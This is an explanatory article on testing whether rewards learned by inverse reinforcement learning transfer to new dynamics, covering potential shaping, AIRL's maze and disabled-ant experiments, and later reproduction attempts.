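# Empirical tests of learned reward transfer in control benchmarks and robotics

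## What does it mean to test whether a learned reward transfers?

Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) is the problem of inferring a reward function from demonstrations of behaviour. Given demonstrations such as a person driving a car or a trained controller walking a simulated robot, an algorithm searches for a numerical objective that would make the observed behaviour the best choice. Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell gave the problem much of its present form in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning* (2000). Engineers use IRL when a task is easier to demonstrate than to write as a formula. *A Survey of Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Arora and Doshi, 2018) gives the example of a car merging onto a congested freeway. A designer can reward the car for matching the speed of the traffic, but must then tune the formula further so that the car also keeps a safe distance from the vehicles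 in front and behind.

The primary use of a learned reward, according to *Invariance in Policy Optimisation* (2022), is to compute an optimal policy, which in practice means training a new controller. If the reward captures the task, that controller should do well even where the physics or the layout has changed. Experimenters check this by freezing the learned reward, training a new controller on it and scoring the controller on the true task. They differ in where they train the controller and what they compare it with, and its score is hard to interpret without knowing both.

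### Policies, rewards and dynamics

Researchers usually describe a task as a Markov decision process. At each step, an agent is in a state, such as a robot's position and joint angles, and takes an action, such as applying a set of motor torques. The dynamics, such as a robot's physics or a maze's walls, are the rule that gives the next state from the current state and action. A reward function assigns a number to each step. A state-only reward depends only on the current state, while other rewards also depend on the action or the next state.

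The return of a run is the sum of its rewards, r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …, where the discount γ usually lies between 0 and 1 so that later rewards count for less. A policy is a rule that picks an action, or a probability for each action, in every state. The value of a state under a policy is the expected return from that state, and a policy is optimal if no other policy has a higher expected return. Reinforcement learning starts from a reward and finds a good policy by trial and error. IRL starts from an expert's behaviour, assumes it is optimal or close to optimal, and infers a reward from it. Many current methods allow for some randomness by modelling the expert as maximising the return plus a bonus for keeping its choices varied, so that better actions are more likely but worse ones still occur.

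Several of the methods under test build on adversarial imitation, which trains a policy against a classifier called the discriminator. In each round of training, the policy acts in the environment, the discriminator learns to distinguish those runs from the expert's demonstrations, and the discriminator's output serves as the reward for the policy's next update. A policy trained this way is a co-trained policy, which papers call the generator or the sampler.

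The discriminator supplies a reward during training but may not leave a usable one at the end. *Learning Robust Rewards with Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Fu, Luo and Levine, 2017) makes this point about generative adversarial imitation learning (GAIL; Ho and Ermon, 2016). Once the policy matches the expert, an ideal discriminator outputs 0.5 for every state and action, so it no longer favours any behaviour. The paper's own algorithm, AIRL, structures the discriminator so that a user can extract a reward from it.

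### Why a reward might travel better than a policy

A copied policy specifies an action for each state, chosen to suit particular dynamics. Arora and Doshi, following Russell, note that even a change in the noise of the dynamics is likely to make the policy unusable, because there is no straightforward way to revise it, whereas the reward stays the same. If the new environment has additional states, a user may only need to extend the reward to them, but might have to discard the policy. The Gradient's *Learning from humans* quotes Ng and Russell's stronger claim that the reward is "the most succinct, robust, and transferable definition of the task".

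Reward transfer matters in practice because demonstrations often come from somewhere safer or cheaper than the place where the reward will be used. *Reward Transfer from Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hao, van der Laan and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of drivers who demonstrate on a closed test track when the resulting controller has to work on city streets. It formalises the problem as two environments that share a reward but have different dynamics. The algorithm learns the reward in the source environment, and somebody reuses it in the target environment. Training in the target optimises the recovered reward from the beginning instead of imitating the source policy, so the resulting behaviour may look quite different from the demonstrations.

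*Off-Policy Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2020) separates changes in dynamics that come from the agent, such as a damaged body, from those that come from its surroundings, such as a moved wall, and holds the goal fixed in both. A damaged robot has to find a new way of moving, while a robot in a rearranged maze may move as before and only needs a new route.

This assumes that the inferred function describes the goal and leaves out the demonstrator's particular way of reaching it. Demonstrations don't guarantee that, because many rewards fit any given set of them, including a reward of zero everywhere, under which every behaviour is equally good. In *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Villin, Freihaut and colleagues (2026) therefore qualify the advantage over a cloned policy, writing that a reward can transfer to unseen dynamics "in principle".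 Whether the reward from a given algorithm does so has to be tested experimentally.

### The retraining test

The usual experiment, here called the retraining test, has five steps.

1. The experimenters choose a task whose true reward they know, train an expert on that reward and record its behaviour. They hide the true reward from the IRL algorithm. For one experiment in *f-IRL* (2020), the expert was a simulated four-legged "ant" that had learned to run forwards, and the demonstrations were 16 recorded runs.
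2. The IRL algorithm learns a reward from these demonstrations in the source environment.
3. The experimenters freeze that reward. From here on its parameters do not change, and neither the demonstrations nor the co-trained policy play any further part.
4. They train a fresh policy, which starts from random initial settings, on the frozen reward. This can happen in the source environment or in the target.
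5. They score the fresh policy with the true reward, which it has never received during training.

Steps 3 and 4 distinguish the test from an ordinary report of imitation performance. In adversarial imitation, the reward keeps changing as the policy learns, and each version only has to improve the current policy. A policy trained from scratch gets one fixed reward and starts with clumsy behaviour that the expert never showed. *On The Fragility of Learned Reward Functions* (McKinney, Krueger and colleagues, 2023) gives perhaps the clearest description of the procedure and calls the new policy a relearner. Its rewards were learned from comparisons between pairs of behaviours instead of demonstrations, but the same logic applies.

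The idea is older than these papers. In *Quantifying Differences in Reward Functions*, Gleave, Dennis and colleagues (2020) call it the "rollout method". They find it in the earliest work on IRL and say that Fu and colleagues extended it to an altered environment.

Arora and Doshi explain why comparing a learned reward with the true reward number by number is misleading, even when experimenters have both. This is a reason to judge the learned reward by training a policy on it. Multiplying a reward by a positive constant, or adding a constant to it, changes the numbers but not the optimal policy. Conversely, two rewards that agree almost everywhere can produce very different behaviour because of a few states where they differ. Comparing policies state by state has a similar weakness, since a single wrong action at a critical point can ruin a task. Arora and Doshi therefore recommend comparing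 the policies' values under the true reward.

Villin and colleagues define transfer in the same spirit. Write V(π) for the expected return of a policy π in a given environment, measured by the true reward. The loss in that environment is then

V(policy optimal for the true reward) − V(policy optimal for the learned reward).

They include the bonus for varied choices in V and take the largest loss over a set of environments. A loss of zero means that the learned reward was as good a training signal as the true one. Experiments with neural networks can only approximate this loss, because training seldom finds the optimal policy for either reward. Calculating it also requires the true reward, so this kind of evidence comes from benchmarks, where somebody wrote the reward down beforehand.

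### What to compare the score with

Returns have no natural scale. In the standard ant task that Fu and colleagues used in 2017, a random policy scored −108.1 and the expert 1537.9, so a score of zero would have been better than random. Interpreting a retraining result requires at least an upper and a lower reference score, and two further comparisons help to explain the result.

The oracle is a policy trained in the target environment on the true reward. It shows how well the reinforcement learning algorithm can perform there when the reward is correct. An ant with missing legs may be unable to run as fast as a healthy one whatever reward it trains on, and without an oracle a reader might wrongly attribute its slowness to the learned reward.

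However, the oracle's performance is not a strict upper limit. Gleave and colleagues (2020) trained policies in a simulated maze where a point must get around a wall to reach a goal, and in a variant with the wall moved. Returns in both mazes are negative, and closer to zero is better. Policies trained on the true reward averaged −5.19 in the original maze and −6.59 in the variant. Policies trained on a reward learned from preference comparisons averaged −5.57 and −5.04, so they beat the oracle in the variant. A learned reward can lead to better returns than the true reward because training is imperfect and some rewards are easier to learn from than others. *Transferable Reward Learning by Dynamics-Agnostic Discriminator Ensemble* (2022) also reports fresh policies that learned faster than the oracle.

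A random policy is the lower baseline. A fresh policy that scores no better than this baseline has gained nothing from the learned reward, and one that scores worse has learned something harmful.

Policy transfer means running a policy learned in the source environment unchanged in the target. It measures how much the change of environment requires different behavior. If the old policy still scores well, the target is too similar to the source to test the reward well. The mazes of Gleave and colleagues differ enough, since policies for the original maze run straight into the wall in the variant. The 2022 ensemble paper also compares the transferred policy with a new one trained on the learned reward, and argues that the new policy would be unlikely to score higher if the reward merely encouraged copying the expert.

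The co-trained policy's score in the source environment shows whether the algorithm succeeded at imitation. Papers on reward learning have often reported only this score, a practice McKinney and colleagues criticize. They argue that if the co-trained policy does well but a new policy trained on the learned reward does badly, the method has learned a policy, and the reward only helped to train it. That is acceptable for users who need only the policy, but not for those who later want to train a different kind of agent, use a stronger learning algorithm, or move to another environment.

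### Three questions that one score can blur

A retraining experiment can test whether a learned reward works for a fresh policy in the source environment, or whether it works under new dynamics. A reward can pass one of these tests and fail the other. Passing either does not establish that the learned reward equals the true one, though readers are tempted to take it as evidence of that.

Retraining at home, in the environment where the reward was learned, is the control for the other tests. If a fresh policy fails in the target environment, the new dynamics may be the cause, or the frozen reward may be unable to train any policy from scratch, even at home. Without the home result, we can't tell which.

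Success in the training environment doesn't show that a learned reward will work under new dynamics either. In an example from Gleave and colleagues, the user prefers state A to B and B to C, but the learned reward ranks them A, C, B. As long as the agent can reach A, it goes there and nobody notices the mistake. In an environment where it can reach only B and C, it goes to C, the state the user likes least.

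A learned reward can produce good behaviour in one environment without being equal to the true reward. Equality also needs a definition, because rewards that look different can be the same for every practical purpose. Gleave and colleagues treat two rewards as equivalent if one can be turned into the other by multiplying it by a positive number and adding a potential shaping term. In their example on a three-by-three grid, a reward given only at a single point is equivalent to one spread over the whole grid. They also propose a distance, EPIC, that compares two reward functions directly, without training a policy. How well a retrained policy's score can substitute for such a comparison is a separate question, partly because training can fail even when the reward is good.

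### Potential shaping

Potential shaping takes any function Φ that assigns a number to each state, called the potential, and adds to the reward the discounted potential of the next state minus that of the current state:

γΦ(next state) − Φ(current state).

Engineers use potential-based shaping to speed up learning, for instance by letting the potential Φ rise as the agent gets closer to a goal. It does not change which policy is best. Over a run that visits states s₀, s₁, s₂ and so on, shaping adds γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀) to the return, then γ(γΦ(s₂) − Φ(s₁)), and so on. The intermediate potentials cancel, leaving γᵀΦ(s_T) − Φ(s₀) after T steps. With a discount γ below 1 and a bounded potential, the first term shrinks towards zero as the run continues, and the second depends only on the starting state. Every policy's return from a given start therefore shifts by the same amount, so the ranking of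 policies stays the same. This holds under any dynamics because the argument makes no assumptions about them.

Ng, Harada and Russell (1999) proved this in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*. They also proved that, without further assumptions about the environment, no other additive term is guaranteed to preserve the optimal policy.

This result is a problem for IRL because an optimal expert behaves identically under the true reward and any shaped version of it, so its demonstrations cannot be used to tell which one it was following. According to Villin and colleagues, data from one environment contain no information about shaping, however many demonstrations the expert provides. Hao and colleagues conclude that, because many rewards fit the same source behaviour, the reward to transfer is well defined only once the analyst has fixed a rule for choosing among them.

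This ambiguity matters when the environment changes, even if shaping is harmless under all dynamics, because a learned reward often does not take the next state as an input.

### A worked example with two routes

The following example is invented for illustration. An agent starts at S and can go left to L or right to R. From either, it can push forward towards the goal G or step back to S. Once in G, it stays there. In the source environment, a wall blocks the way from R to G, so only the left-hand route works. In the target environment, the wall blocks the way from L to G, so only the right-hand route works. An agent that pushes against a wall stays where it is. The true reward is 1 for each step in G and 0 elsewhere, and the discount is 0.9.

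Under the best policy in the source, G is worth 1 + 0.9 + 0.81 + ... = 10. L is one step from G, so it is worth 0.9 × 10 = 9, and S is worth 0.9 × 9 = 8.1. From R, the agent's best move is back to S, so R is worth 0.9 × 8.1 = 7.29.

Suppose an IRL algorithm has learned a reward equal to the advantage of each action in the source. The advantage is the reward for the step, plus the discounted value of the next state, minus the value of the current state. It is zero for the best action and negative for a worse one. Going left from S has advantage 0.9 × 9 − 8.1 = 0, and going right has 0.9 × 7.29 − 8.1 = −1.539. One reason to consider this reward is that Fu and colleagues show that a simple form of their discriminator, with no restriction on the reward, converges to the advantage. The table lists the advantages of all the actions and the rewards the agent receives in the target when the shaping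 uses the state it actually reaches.

| Action | Leads to, in source | Frozen advantage reward | Leads to, in target | Shaped reward on the actual next state, in target |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| S, go left | L | 0 | L | 0 |
| S, go right | R | −1.539 | R | −1.539 |
| L, push forward | G | 0 | L (wall) | −0.9 |
| L, step back | S | −1.71 | S | −1.71 |
| R, push forward | R (wall) | −0.729 | G | 1.71 |
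| R, step back | S | 0 | S | 0 |
| G, stay | G | 0 | G | 0 |

In the source environment, the frozen advantage reward gives zero reward for going left and then pushing forward, and negative reward for any departure from this. A new policy trained on it there therefore goes to G and earns the full true return of 8.1.

In the target, the same policy is still optimal under the frozen reward. Going left gives a reward of 0, and so does each step of pushing forward at L, although a wall now blocks the agent there. The right-hand route gives −1.539 at S and −0.729 at R, a discounted total of about −2.195. The fresh policy therefore goes left and pushes at the wall forever, for a learned return of 0. Its true return is also 0, while an oracle's is 8.1. Policy transfer also gives 0, so retraining gains nothing over copying the policy. A policy that chose among its available actions at random would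 sometimes reach G, and its true return would be about 4.72.

The last column uses the true reward and the same potential, the source values, but computes each shaping reward from the state the agent actually reaches. Each push against L's wall now gives 0.9 × 9 − 9 = −0.9, and the left-hand route totals −8.1. The right-hand route gives −1.539 on the first step and 1.71 on the second, which is discounted to 0.9 × 1.71 = 1.539, for a total of 0. The fresh policy therefore goes right and gets the full true return of 8.1. Each total equals the route's true return (0 for left, 8.1 for right) minus the potential of the starting state, as follows from the cancellation argument.

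The potential assigns the same numbers to the states in both cases. The harm comes from calculating the shaping under the source's transition rule and fixing the result to each state and action. "Push forward at L" received a reward of 0 because it led to G in the source, and the frozen reward still assigns 0 although the action no longer leads there. Fu and colleagues call such a reward entangled with the dynamics. They warn about shaped rewards in general, but the reward in their worked example is a function of state and action that incorporates the old transition rule. Their warning, read as applying to such rewards, is consistent with the proof that shaping on the actual next state is safe everywhere.

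A state-only reward does not assign values to actions, so the algorithm cannot fold anything into them. If it had learned a reward of 1 in G and 0 elsewhere, with or without an added constant, the fresh policy in the target would have gone right and earned 8.1. But the state-only restriction alone does not guarantee this result. A reward of 1 in G and 0.95 in L is also state-only and leads to the same optimal policy in the source. In the target, however, waiting at L forever has a return of 8.55 under this learned reward, compared with 8.1 for the right-hand route, so the fresh policy ends up at the wall again.

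Fu and colleagues exclude such cases by assuming that the true reward is itself state-only, that the learned reward reproduces the graded preferences of a slightly random expert across all states and actions, and that the dynamics link the states closely enough. They prove that the learned reward then equals the true one up to a constant. The two-route environment meets the condition on links, so one could detect the 0.95 at L from an expert's full table of action probabilities, but not from a handful of demonstrations that all go left and then forward.

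## What did the first shifted-maze and disabled-ant experiments find?

In October 2017, Fu and colleagues tested their algorithm, adversarial inverse reinforcement learning (AIRL), on three pairs of environments that had the same reward but different dynamics. In a small maze with a moved wall, new policies trained on AIRL's state-only reward scored almost as well as an oracle trained on the true reward. On a simulated four-legged robot with two damaged legs, policies trained on the state-only reward reached about 41% of the oracle's score, while every other method scored below zero. Rewards that could also depend on the action did not transfer in any of the three tests.

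### The discriminator

AIRL builds on a theoretical proposal in *A Connection Between Generative Adversarial Networks, Inverse Reinforcement Learning, and Energy-Based Models* (Finn, Christiano and colleagues, 2016). An ordinary discriminator has to learn both how likely the expert is to produce a given run and how likely the current policy is to produce it. But the algorithm already has the policy and can calculate the second probability directly. Finn and colleagues put that value into the discriminator, so it only has to learn the first probability, which they write in terms of a learned reward. The best setting of the learned part then no longer depends on the policy. They proved that adversarial training with such a discriminator is equivalent to an existing IRL algorithm called guided cost learning.

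Their version classifies whole runs. Fu and colleagues call it GAN-GCL, believe they were the first to implement it, and found that it learned poorly because estimates based on whole runs vary too much. AIRL classifies single steps instead. In its simplest form, the discriminator is

D(s, a) = exp f(s, a) / (exp f(s, a) + π(a|s)),

where f is the learned function, π(a|s) is the probability that the current policy picks action a in state s, and D is the estimated probability that the step came from the expert.

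Suppose that the expert and the current policy visit a state equally often, and that the expert picks a certain action there 80% of the time while the policy picks it 20% of the time. The best discriminator outputs 0.8 / (0.8 + 0.2) = 0.8, which requires exp f = 0.8. Once the policy matches the expert, the output falls to 0.8 / (0.8 + 0.8) = 0.5, as it does in GAIL, but exp f is still 0.8. So f still contains the expert's preferences even though the discriminator's output no longer favours any action.

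At the optimum, f is the logarithm of the expert's action probability. For an expert that maximises its return plus a bonus for varied choices, this logarithm equals the action's advantage. The advantage failed as a reward in the two-route example, so Fu and colleagues did not want to freeze f itself.

### Separating the reward from the shaping

They split f into a reward term g and a shaping term h:

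f(s, a, s′) = g(s, a) + γh(s′) − h(s),

where s′ is the next state. The split achieves little by itself. As long as g can depend on the action, it can absorb the entire advantage, and h can be zero everywhere. For transfer, Fu and colleagues therefore let g depend on the state alone. It then contributes the same number whatever the agent does in that state, and preferences between actions can only enter through h(s′).

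If one ignores the bonus for varied choices, going left from S in the two-route example had an advantage of 0 and going right had an advantage of −1.539. A state-only g adds the same amount to both, so the difference has to come from 0.9 × (h(L) − h(R)). This gives h(L) − h(R) = 1.71, exactly the difference between the two states' values of 9 and 7.29. So h captures how much better L was than R in the source, and after training the user extracts g and discards h.

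Fu and colleagues prove that g equals the true reward up to a constant and h equals the optimal value function up to a constant. Their proof for AIRL assumes a state-only true reward, sufficient links between states, deterministic dynamics, and training that has reached the optimum. *On Reward Transferability in Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) still presents the g and h split and the guarantee for state-only rewards in much the same form.

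The condition on links requires that chains of links connect every pair of states, where two states are linked if the agent can reach both from some common state in one step. *A Primer on Maximum Causal Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022) points out that an ordinary grid fails this condition. If every move leads to a neighbouring cell and the cells are coloured like a checkerboard, no link joins a white cell to a black one. Adding a "stay" action fixes this. Fu and colleagues state that all the environments in their experiments satisfy the condition, but the *Primer* leaves open whether standard benchmarks in MuJoCo, a physics simulator, do. It adds that AIRL has no general guarantee of reaching the global optimum. It is therefore uncertain whether the theorem covers the simulated robot.

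Fu and colleagues also claim the converse, that a reward that works under all dynamics must depend only on the state. This is too strong as they state it, for rewards that may depend on the next state, because shaping on the state the agent reaches also works under all dynamics. The *Primer* extends that result to policies with the bonus for varied choices. The counterexample in Fu and colleagues' proof is a reward on states and actions, and the warning holds for rewards of that kind.

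Restricting g also has a practical drawback. *Hybrid-AIRL* (2025) uses the state-action form because training the state-only form requires the actual next state, which is unavailable in many offline or partially observable problems.

### The training loop

AIRL alternates between updating the discriminator and the policy, as other adversarial imitation methods do, and trains the discriminator by logistic regression. The policy's reward in each round is

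log D − log(1 − D) = f − log π(a|s).

The first term is the learned function and the second is a bonus for actions that the policy rarely takes, so the policy is trained on the same problem that IRL assumes the expert was solving. Any reinforcement learning algorithm can update the policy. Fu and colleagues used trust region policy optimisation (TRPO), which limits how far one update can change the policy, for every method they compared on the maze and the ant.

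According to the paper's appendix, AIRL's reward term g was linear and its h term was a two-layer neural network, while GAN-GCL and GAIL used two-layer networks as discriminators. A comparison between AIRL and GAN-GCL therefore varies both the reward model's architecture and the training objective.

The other detail is that Fu and colleagues trained the discriminator on samples from the previous 20 rounds as well as the current one, for both AIRL and GAN-GCL. They warn that a reward learned through a discriminator tends to explain behaviour only near the current policy and may lose the signal it gave to an earlier one, so the final reward is hard to optimise from scratch. They describe using older samples as a partial remedy and report no comparison without them, so it is unknown how much this contributed to the successful transfers.

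### Random tabular problems

In the simplest test, Fu and colleagues used problems with 16 states, 4 actions and a randomly generated transition matrix, which gives the chances of moving between states under each action. The agent started in state 1 and earned a reward of 1 for any action it took from state 0. They stored the learned functions as tables and computed policies by soft value iteration, which works out the best policy from the transition matrix instead of finding it by trial and error. A failure would therefore suggest a problem with the reward rather than a weak learning algorithm.

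AIRL recovered the true reward up to a constant when it learned a state-only reward, and a shaped advantage when it learned a state-action reward. Fu and colleagues then drew a new transition matrix and computed a policy for each learned reward, which they kept fixed. The policy for the state-only reward performed as well as one for the true reward, while the policy for the state-action reward did only marginally better than picking actions uniformly at random.

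The theory predicts this result, and the setting was chosen to suit the theory. The true reward depended only on the state, and a table can represent any function of 16 states exactly. The two larger tasks tested the same idea with continuous states and policies learned by trial and error.

### The moved wall and the disabled ant

In the maze, a point moves in two dimensions towards a fixed goal. It has to pass to the left of a wall in the source environment and to the right of it in the target environment. An agent that repeats the expert's movements runs into the wall in the target environment.

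The second task changes the agent's body. In the source environment, a four-legged ant learns to run forwards. For the target environment, Fu and colleagues disabled and shrank its two front legs, so it needed a very different gait.

Fu and colleagues learned rewards with AIRL and GAN-GCL, each in a state-only and a state-action version, and trained new policies on them in the target environment. For comparison, they trained an oracle on the true reward with TRPO and ran a GAIL policy from the source environment without retraining it. GAIL, introduced in *Generative Adversarial Imitation Learning* (Ho and Ermon, 2016), trains a policy to visit states and take actions as often as the expert does. Its discriminator has no special structure, so Fu and colleagues treated GAIL as a source of policies, not rewards.

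The scores are mean returns under the true reward over five runs, and higher is better.

| Method | What transfers | Maze, wall moved | Ant, front legs disabled |
|---|---|---|---|
| GAN-GCL | State-action reward | −40.2 | −44.8 |
| GAN-GCL | State-only reward | −41.8 | −43.4 |
| AIRL | State-action reward | −31.2 | −41.4 |
| AIRL | State-only reward | −8.82 | 130.3 |
| GAIL | Policy, unchanged | −29.9 | −58.8 |
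| Oracle (TRPO) | True reward | −8.45 | 315.5 |

In the maze, policies trained on the state-only AIRL reward scored within 0.37 of the oracle, and they were the only ones trained on a learned reward that consistently reached the goal. Fu and colleagues report that a plot of this reward shows little shaping. New policies trained on the state-action reward tried to take the old path, which the wall now blocked. They scored −31.2, slightly worse than the −29.9 of the GAIL policy copied from the old maze.

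The ant result is harder to interpret. The state-only reward led to a score of 130.3, about 41% of the oracle's 315.5. That percentage uses zero as the baseline, because the paper doesn't report a random policy's score on the disabled ant. Measured from the copied GAIL policy's score of −58.8, the state-only reward closed about 51% of the gap to the oracle. By either measure, roughly half of the possible improvement was missing. Fu and colleagues introduce their transfer results as "optimal or near-optimal behavior", which is accurate for the maze but not for the ant.

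The table also doesn't show how much the five runs differed. This probably matters little in the maze, where the gap between AIRL's two versions is much wider than the 0.37 separating the better one from the oracle. On the ant, a mean of 130.3 could come from five mediocre runs or from a few good ones and some failures, and the two cases would suggest different faults in the reward or the training.

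Still, the disabled ant did learn to move forwards, in a way that the demonstrations had not shown. The healthy ant ran sideways. According to the paper, the disabled one first turned to face the direction of travel and then crawled with its two hind legs. On their project page, Fu, Luo and Levine say instead that it turned around and crawled backwards. In both accounts, the ant reorients itself before it crawls, which a reward that merely encouraged the expert's movements would be unlikely to produce. The copied GAIL policy, which was near-optimal on the healthy ant, failed to move the disabled one forwards at all, as did the policies trained on the other learned rewards.

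### What the comparisons isolate

The clearest evidence for the state-only restriction comes from comparing AIRL with and without it. Dropping the action from the reward raised the mean score by about 22 points in the maze and 172 on the ant, and in the tabular problems it changed the behaviour from nearly random to optimal. The restriction helped in all three cases, but the sizes of the gains can't be compared because the units differ.

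Restricting GAN-GCL to a state-only reward made almost no difference, lowering its score by 1.6 in the maze and raising it by 1.4 on the ant. A state-only reward is therefore not enough, because the algorithm must also find a good one. Fu and colleagues suggest that GAN-GCL could in principle learn a transferable reward, but they found that it performed badly even in the original tasks. Its poor scores in the target environments may therefore have nothing to do with the change in dynamics, so AIRL's lead over it is weak evidence about transfer.

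GAIL's row shows how badly the old behaviour fits the new environment, which confirms that both targets were demanding. It does not show what a fresh policy would have learned from GAIL's frozen discriminator. The paper's argument against using that discriminator as a reward applies to an ideal discriminator, which a real training run may not produce.

### What the source-environment scores measure

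Fu and colleagues also tested how well the methods imitated an expert on four standard tasks with unchanged dynamics. They gave each method 50 expert demonstrations and again averaged the scores over five runs. The scores for state-only AIRL appear in one version of the paper but not in another.

| Task | Random policy | GAN-GCL | GAIL | AIRL, state-only | AIRL, state-action | Expert |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
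| Pendulum | −654.5 | −261.5 | −226.0 | −221.5 | −204.7 | −179.6 |
| Ant | −108.1 | 460.6 | 1358.7 | 1089.3 | 1238.6 | 1537.9 |
| Swimmer | −11.5 | −10.6 | 140.2 | 136.4 | 139.1 | 141.1 |
| Half-cheetah | −988.4 | −670.7 | 1642.8 | 891.9 | 1839.8 | 1811.2 |

GAN-GCL barely beat a random policy on the swimmer, a simulated snake-like robot. State-action AIRL did about as well as GAIL overall, which Fu and colleagues take as evidence that IRL need not be less efficient than direct imitation.

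The state-only version scored lower than the state-action version on all four tasks. The difference was small on the swimmer, but on the half-cheetah, a two-legged running robot, the score fell by more than half. One possible explanation is that a state-only reward cannot penalize actions, such as large motor torques. Choosing the state-only form for a better chance of transfer may therefore mean giving up some performance in the source environment.

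All of these scores come from policies trained together with the reward. Fu and colleagues did not report results for a new policy trained on the frozen reward in the original maze or with the healthy ant. On the project page, they argue that the usual practice of judging a learned reward in its training environment resembles "testing on your training set". This is a good reason to also test under new dynamics, but retraining in the original environment is still needed as a control.

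Without that control, the disabled ant's score of 130.3 could reflect errors in the reward that mattered only once the body changed, or a reward that was a poor training signal even for the healthy ant. The second is a serious possibility, given the warning about rewards that are hard to optimise from scratch.

The omission matters less in the maze. The frozen reward trained a new policy to within 0.37 of the oracle in the target maze, so it can evidently train a policy from scratch, at least with the wall in its new position.

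Later work reused the ant experiment and left this gap open. Qureshi, Boots and Yip (2019), in *Adversarial Imitation via Variational Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, report significantly better results than earlier IRL methods, including in transfer tests with altered dynamics or body structure. They adapted their code from the *inverse-rl* repository, and its instructions list three steps for the ant: collect expert data, run IRL, and transfer to the disabled ant. None of these steps trains a new policy on the healthy ant.

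## Have later studies reproduced the maze and ant results?

Later studies have partly reproduced the results. In one study that kept the original training algorithm, the disabled ant trained on a state-only AIRL reward scored about 41% of the oracle's score, the same share as in 2017. Three other groups could not get AIRL, or a close variant of it, to work on the ant. All three used a newer reinforcement learning algorithm, soft actor-critic (SAC), and a 2024 paper argues that SAC itself makes the learned reward worse. New reward-learning methods have reached 81% and 85% of the oracle's score on ants with damaged front legs, but in both cases the method's inventors ran the test.

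TRPO, which Fu and colleagues used, is an on-policy algorithm, meaning that it learns only from runs that the current policy has just made. SAC is an off-policy algorithm that stores old experience and trains on it repeatedly, so it needs fewer new runs. It also maximises a bonus for varied choices in addition to the return.

### A reproduction with the original algorithm

Qureshi, Boots and Yip first circulated *Adversarial Imitation via Variational Inverse Reinforcement Learning* in 2018. They ran both versions of AIRL as baselines, using five random seeds and the settings Fu and colleagues had suggested. On the disabled ant, new policies averaged 175.5 when trained on the state-only reward and 46.1 when trained on the state-action reward, against 432.7 for a policy that TRPO had trained on the true reward. In the maze with the moved wall, the scores were −8.07 with the state-only reward,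 −19.28 with the state-action reward and −4.98 with the true reward.

Fu and colleagues found the same order, and the ant's share of the oracle's score is almost identical. The maze result is somewhat weaker, since the state-only reward ended 3.09 below the oracle, compared with 0.37 in 2017. Qureshi and colleagues also report the spread between runs, which the original results lacked. The standard deviation on the ant was 27.3, which suggests that the five runs were similarly mediocre rather than a mix of successes and failures. Because Qureshi and colleagues adapted Fu and colleagues' code, their study shows that other people can reproduce the result with that code, but not that someone could get the same scores by rebuilding AIRL from its description.

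Their own method, empowerment-regularised AIRL (EAIRL), did much better than either baseline. Empowerment measures how much an agent's choice of action influences the state it reaches next. An ant on its back has little empowerment because most of its movements barely change its state. To estimate empowerment, the method trains a second model to predict the action from the states before and after it, which is easy only where different actions have different effects. EAIRL uses empowerment to replace the freely learned function h in AIRL's shaping term, and also as a bonus that discourages the co-trained policy from becoming a narrow copy of the expert.

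The reward EAIRL learns depends on the action as well as the state. Fu and colleagues had found that such rewards do not transfer, but the disabled ant trained on EAIRL's reward scored 348.4, or 81% of the oracle's score. EAIRL's reward outperformed AIRL's state-only reward in both the ant and maze tests. Qureshi and colleagues point out that the ant's true reward includes a penalty for large torques. AIRL's state-only reward has no such penalty, and ants trained on it moved aggressively and sometimes flipped over after a few steps.

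That is a plausible reason why AIRL reached less than half of the oracle's score. It doesn't explain how EAIRL's reward avoids absorbing the old dynamics, which the state-action version of AIRL failed to do. The paper's derivation shows that the co-trained policy maximises the learned reward plus bonuses for empowerment and varied choices, but nothing in it makes the learned reward independent of the source environment. The case for EAIRL therefore rests on its scores in two tasks.

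### Three groups that could not reproduce it

Samin Yeasar Arnob's *Off-Policy Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (May 2020) replaced AIRL's TRPO with SAC. It kept AIRL's structured discriminator and learned a state-only reward, but trained the policy on the reward term alone, without the shaping term or AIRL's bonus for rare actions. The policy trained alongside the reward learned to behave like the expert on the healthy ant. Training with this reward failed on the disabled ant. Reward transfer succeeded in the maze with the moved wall, though the scores varied widely across ten seeds.

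Arnob continued to train the source policy instead of starting with a fresh one, so this was not quite a retraining test. He notes that an already trained policy explores little. The disabled ant may therefore have failed because its policy was stuck in the old gait, even if the reward was sound.

Arnob tried to make the policy more flexible by combining four or eight simpler policies, weighted by another network. Retraining only that network did not solve the moved-wall maze, but retraining everything did, and scores varied less with eight component policies. Starting runs from random points along an expert's path also helped in the maze, but this gives the learner information that is not available in the standard test. None of these approaches worked on the ant. Arnob suggests that Fu and colleagues' changes to the ant's legs may have favoured their method, but he used the same ant, so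 this does not explain why a reward from TRPO worked on it and his did not.

Ni, Sikchi and colleagues had similar trouble later in 2020, when they tested their own method in *f-IRL*. They ran AIRL on the disabled ant but "couldn't match the performance reported" in 2017, so they copied Fu and colleagues' published figures as baselines. Their table mistakenly lists the transferred GAIL policy's score on the disabled ant as −29.9, which is GAIL's score in the maze. The correct score for the ant is −58.8. The error does not change the ranking of the methods.

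A more serious problem is that the two learned rewards were tested with different training algorithms. New policies trained with SAC on the f-IRL reward scored 141.1, while the borrowed AIRL score of 130.3 came from TRPO. The difference of 10.8 is therefore weak evidence about which reward is better. Ni and colleagues also mention that they did not know how many demonstrations Fu and colleagues had used, so they could not repeat the experiment exactly.

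*OPIRL* (Hoshino, Ota and colleagues, 2021) reports the third failure, with AIRL as a baseline for a new method. Policies trained on AIRL's reward averaged −44.4 in the moved-wall maze and −9.1 on an ant with two shortened front legs. The maze score was worse than that of imitation policies transferred unchanged.

The last two failures are weak evidence against the 2017 finding, because AIRL also did badly in these groups' ordinary imitation tests. If an algorithm cannot imitate the expert, the reward it learns is probably wrong even before the dynamics change. Ni and colleagues tested a version of AIRL rebuilt around SAC. After what they call "tremendous tuning", it reached 19% of the expert's score on the half-cheetah and roughly zero on three other robots, including a healthy ant. Hoshino and colleagues saw AIRL fail on nearly all of their imitation tasks and attribute this to their limit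 of one million environment steps.

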